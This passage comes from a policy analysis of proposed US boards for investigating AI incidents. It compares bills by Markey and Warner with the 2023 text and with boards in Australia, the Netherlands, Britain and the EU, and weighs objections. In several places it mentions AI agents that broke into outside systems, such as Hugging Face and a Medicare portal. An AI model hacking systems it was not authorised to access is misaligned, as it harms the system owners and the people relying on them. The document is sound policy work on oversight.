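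None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. A House hearing on 2 December gave some idea of how they might be received. Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new regulation, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

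### What the proposals leave out

Inquiries into floods and storms suggest eight tests for an investigating body. The table applies them to the 2023 text and to the Markey and Warner bills. "Not reported" means Johnson mentions no such provision in Markey's bill.

| Test | 2023 text | Markey | Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Homeland Security Secretary picks up to 20 members | President nominates five; Senate confirms | Five federal officials pick members; Commerce Secretary adds outside experts |
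| Trigger | President, Secretary or two thirds of the board | Hacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure; near misses | None |
| Compulsory access | Subpoenas, but not to government bodies | Subpoenas | None |
| Protected testimony | Yes, if given voluntarily | Not reported | Database reports are exempt from public disclosure |
| Technical staff | Permanent staff, with no skills specified | Engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts | Expert members, but no investigators |
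| Ability to rerun the model | No specific power | Not reported | No; the National Security Agency gets models before release |
| Publication | Secretary shares the report, or parts of it | Not reported | Public database, after consulting the developer |
| Duty to answer recommendations | None | Not reported | None |

Markey's trigger may be too narrow to cover the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. Hugging Face is a private company, but a board could argue that it qualifies because the US government counts information technology as critical infrastructure. A developer that wanted to delay could dispute this in court. The Medicare breach would be even harder to include because the portal belonged to a foreign government. A safer rule would cover any unauthorised access by an agent that an American company built or ran, and let the board choose which cases deserve a full investigation.

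The board also needs to be able to start work without anyone's permission. Under the 2023 text, two thirds of the members could convene it, which would help if an administration didn't want an incident examined. But the same text barred the board from subpoenaing government bodies. A board investigating the Medicare breach under that rule could have obtained OpenAI's records without being able to compel an American agency to explain why nobody had read an email.

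The 2023 text's protection for testimony gives companies a good reason to cooperate early. If a company hands over documents voluntarily or after a simple request, regulators can't use them to punish it, and courts generally can't admit them as evidence. The company loses this protection if the board has to issue a subpoena.

The text would work less well for AI because it was written for companies that hackers had attacked. It lets prosecutors use what the board learns against anyone suspected of having "committed" the incident. In an ordinary breach that means the hackers, but if a developer's own agents did the hacking, it might mean the developer, and the company's lawyers would surely notice that risk. A new bill should protect what employees tell the board even when their employer is a suspect, while leaving prosecutors free to obtain the logs on their own.

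None of the American proposals clearly provides for rerunning a model, though this may be the best way to find out why an agent attacked. Warner's bill comes closest. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA could then, in principle, repeat an incident. But the AI Risk Board would have no right to ask it to, and the rule would not cover an internal model such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A board needs the power to make a developer keep the model involved and run it on a sealed machine as investigators direct.

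Publication is easier to fix. The 2023 text would have let the Homeland Security Secretary decide how much of a report the public saw, even if the department had performed badly. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its own findings, and an AI board should too, withholding only details that would help someone carry out an attack. A duty to reply would be just as easy to add. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer that board, and Congress could give AI developers and the relevant agencies the same deadline.

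A board's staff matter more than its choice of members. The 2023 text allowed up to 20 members and offered no pay to those from outside government, so most of them would have kept jobs in the industry. The text also barred them from cases in which their employer had a financial interest. That rule could exclude most outside experts from almost every AI case, because a handful of AI companies compete with or invest in one another. Markey's small board with its own engineers would avoid much of this problem.

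### Boards outside the United States

Australia already has something close to what Markey wants. Its Cyber Security Act 2024 created a Cyber Incident Review Board to examine serious incidents without assigning blame. If a company refuses a request for documents, the board can require it to produce them. The Act specifically mentions incidents that involve novel or complex methods, and the Medicare breach looks like a good case for the board. The main weakness is that a minister must approve the terms of reference, which is awkward when the victim is a government portal. The board might also struggle to enforce a demand for records held in California.

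The Dutch Safety Board can investigate accidents in almost any field. In 2012 it reported on a hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the digital certificates the government used to secure its websites. In 2021 it reported on security holes in software from the company Citrix. The board had to learn about computer security, much as a flood commission has to learn about dams, but it already had investigators, legal powers and a reputation. A smaller country that expects few AI incidents could set up a similar board covering many fields instead of one for AI alone.

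Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles without assigning blame. It is one of the few laws that apply the aviation model directly to AI, though only on roads.

The EU relies mainly on regulators. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can review major cyber incidents to draw lessons from them, but only when the Commission or a network of national authorities asks and the countries concerned agree. The Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models and can demand access to a model to evaluate it. The EU therefore passes the rerun test, unlike the American bills. But the Commission can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so engineers who know this will be guarded in what they tell it.

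### Objections to a board

An AI investigation board would not cost very much. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at industrial plants, has a few dozen staff and a budget of about $14 million a year. AI specialists earn more than most chemical engineers, and METR used about $400,000 of model credits on one investigation, so an AI board might cost several times that. For comparison, the AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for companies that break its rules, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action bipartisan House bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

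Critics can also point out that many authorities are already involved. State attorneys general have sent subpoenas, Congress has held hearings, and California collects incident reports. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, and other members suggested at the December hearing that existing law might be enough. They may be right about punishment, since prosecutors have hardly begun to test consumer protection and hacking laws on AI. But those authorities are asking whether a company broke the law, and they could settle a case without publishing why the agents attacked. Critics can fairly object to the burden on companies, but the government could reduce it by letting a developer file one report that goes to every authority entitled to see it.

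Secrecy is a more serious problem. Full transcripts of a successful hack are partly instructions for repeating it, and a board that stored them would attract hackers. The board could instead leave most of the data on the developer's premises and inspect it there, as METR did, provided it also had the power to return without an invitation. The board that reviewed Microsoft published a frank report even though the case involved Chinese espionage against American officials.

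Safety specialists worry most that a board would discourage reporting. If each near miss brings a subpoena, companies may stop looking for near misses. Aviation addresses this by separating the collection of reports from enforcement. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses to NASA, which doesn't license pilots or fine airlines, and which removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. AI engineers could similarly report to a separate body that removes names before passing cases to the board, and the board could use its subpoenas only for actual break-ins. However, the aviation scheme relies on reports from individuals, and even without names, a single AI near miss may be easy to trace to one of half a dozen companies.

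Few people can investigate a frontier model, and most of them work for the companies that build them. The National Transportation Safety Board has the same problem with aircraft, so it lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts. Their engineers work under the Board's investigators, their lawyers may not take part, and the Board alone decides what caused the accident. An AI board could borrow OpenAI's engineers on the same terms to investigate an OpenAI model. It should also borrow some from a competitor or a university, because OpenAI's engineers may not think to question a practice that everyone at the company takes for granted.

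The hardest objection to answer is that politicians could capture the board or neglect it. A law is more durable than an executive order, and limits on how many members can belong to one party help a little. But in May 2025 President Trump removed the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board before his term was over, and the administration then proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board. A board can also fail if its seats stay empty. For much of 2020 and 2021 the Chemical Safety Board had only one member, and unfinished investigations piled up. Markey's five members would each need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote, so a president who disliked the board could nominate nobody. The bill should let members stay until their successors arrive, and let career staff open investigations and preserve evidence when seats are empty.

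### A standing board or a commission for each disaster

Countries mostly set up a separate commission for each flood they investigate. The government appoints a judge or an engineer, who hires staff, learns the subject, writes a report and leaves. The government can choose someone whose reputation suits the case, give them a broad remit and spend more on a bigger disaster. The head of a commission does not need the industry's goodwill after the inquiry ends. A commission can also examine politicians and decades of planning, which technical boards tend to avoid.

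An inquiry set up after a disaster is slow to start, and whoever appoints it may be implicated, as the mayor of Auckland was. Each new team also has to learn how to do the job. Even the Queensland commission, which began within weeks and had a capable judge and strong powers, took most of a year to discover that it had copied an unreliable chronology. A permanent team that had caught an engineer writing the history of his own decisions in an earlier case might have looked for the problem sooner.

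The case for a standing board is stronger for AI than for floods, mainly because AI incidents are more frequent and more alike. In 2026 the public learned of at least seven cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta got into outside systems. British inquiries take 40 months on average, so a government that appointed one for each case would have seven running at once, all requesting similar logs and interviewing some of the same people. A standing board could investigate two or three cases in depth and keep comparable records on the rest. A commission on a single incident would also have no good reason to collect alerts that were not followed by a breach. A standing board could collect them from every company and estimate how often a given kind of alert precedes a breach.

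The board would also still exist when the next model came out, so it could ask whether the developer had made the changes it promised and whether they had worked. Most commissions disband before anyone can answer those questions.

The board's familiarity with the industry would also be its main weakness. After ten years, its investigators would know many people at the large developers, and some would hope to work there. They should therefore have to wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they have investigated.

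A government could have a standing board investigate break-ins and near misses, and still appoint a commission if an AI system killed many people or if officials had ignored clear warnings. The board would secure the logs and the model on the first day, then hand them over to the commission. A commission would be particularly valuable if the board had investigated the same developer a year earlier and accepted its repairs, because the board would then be a witness in the new inquiry.
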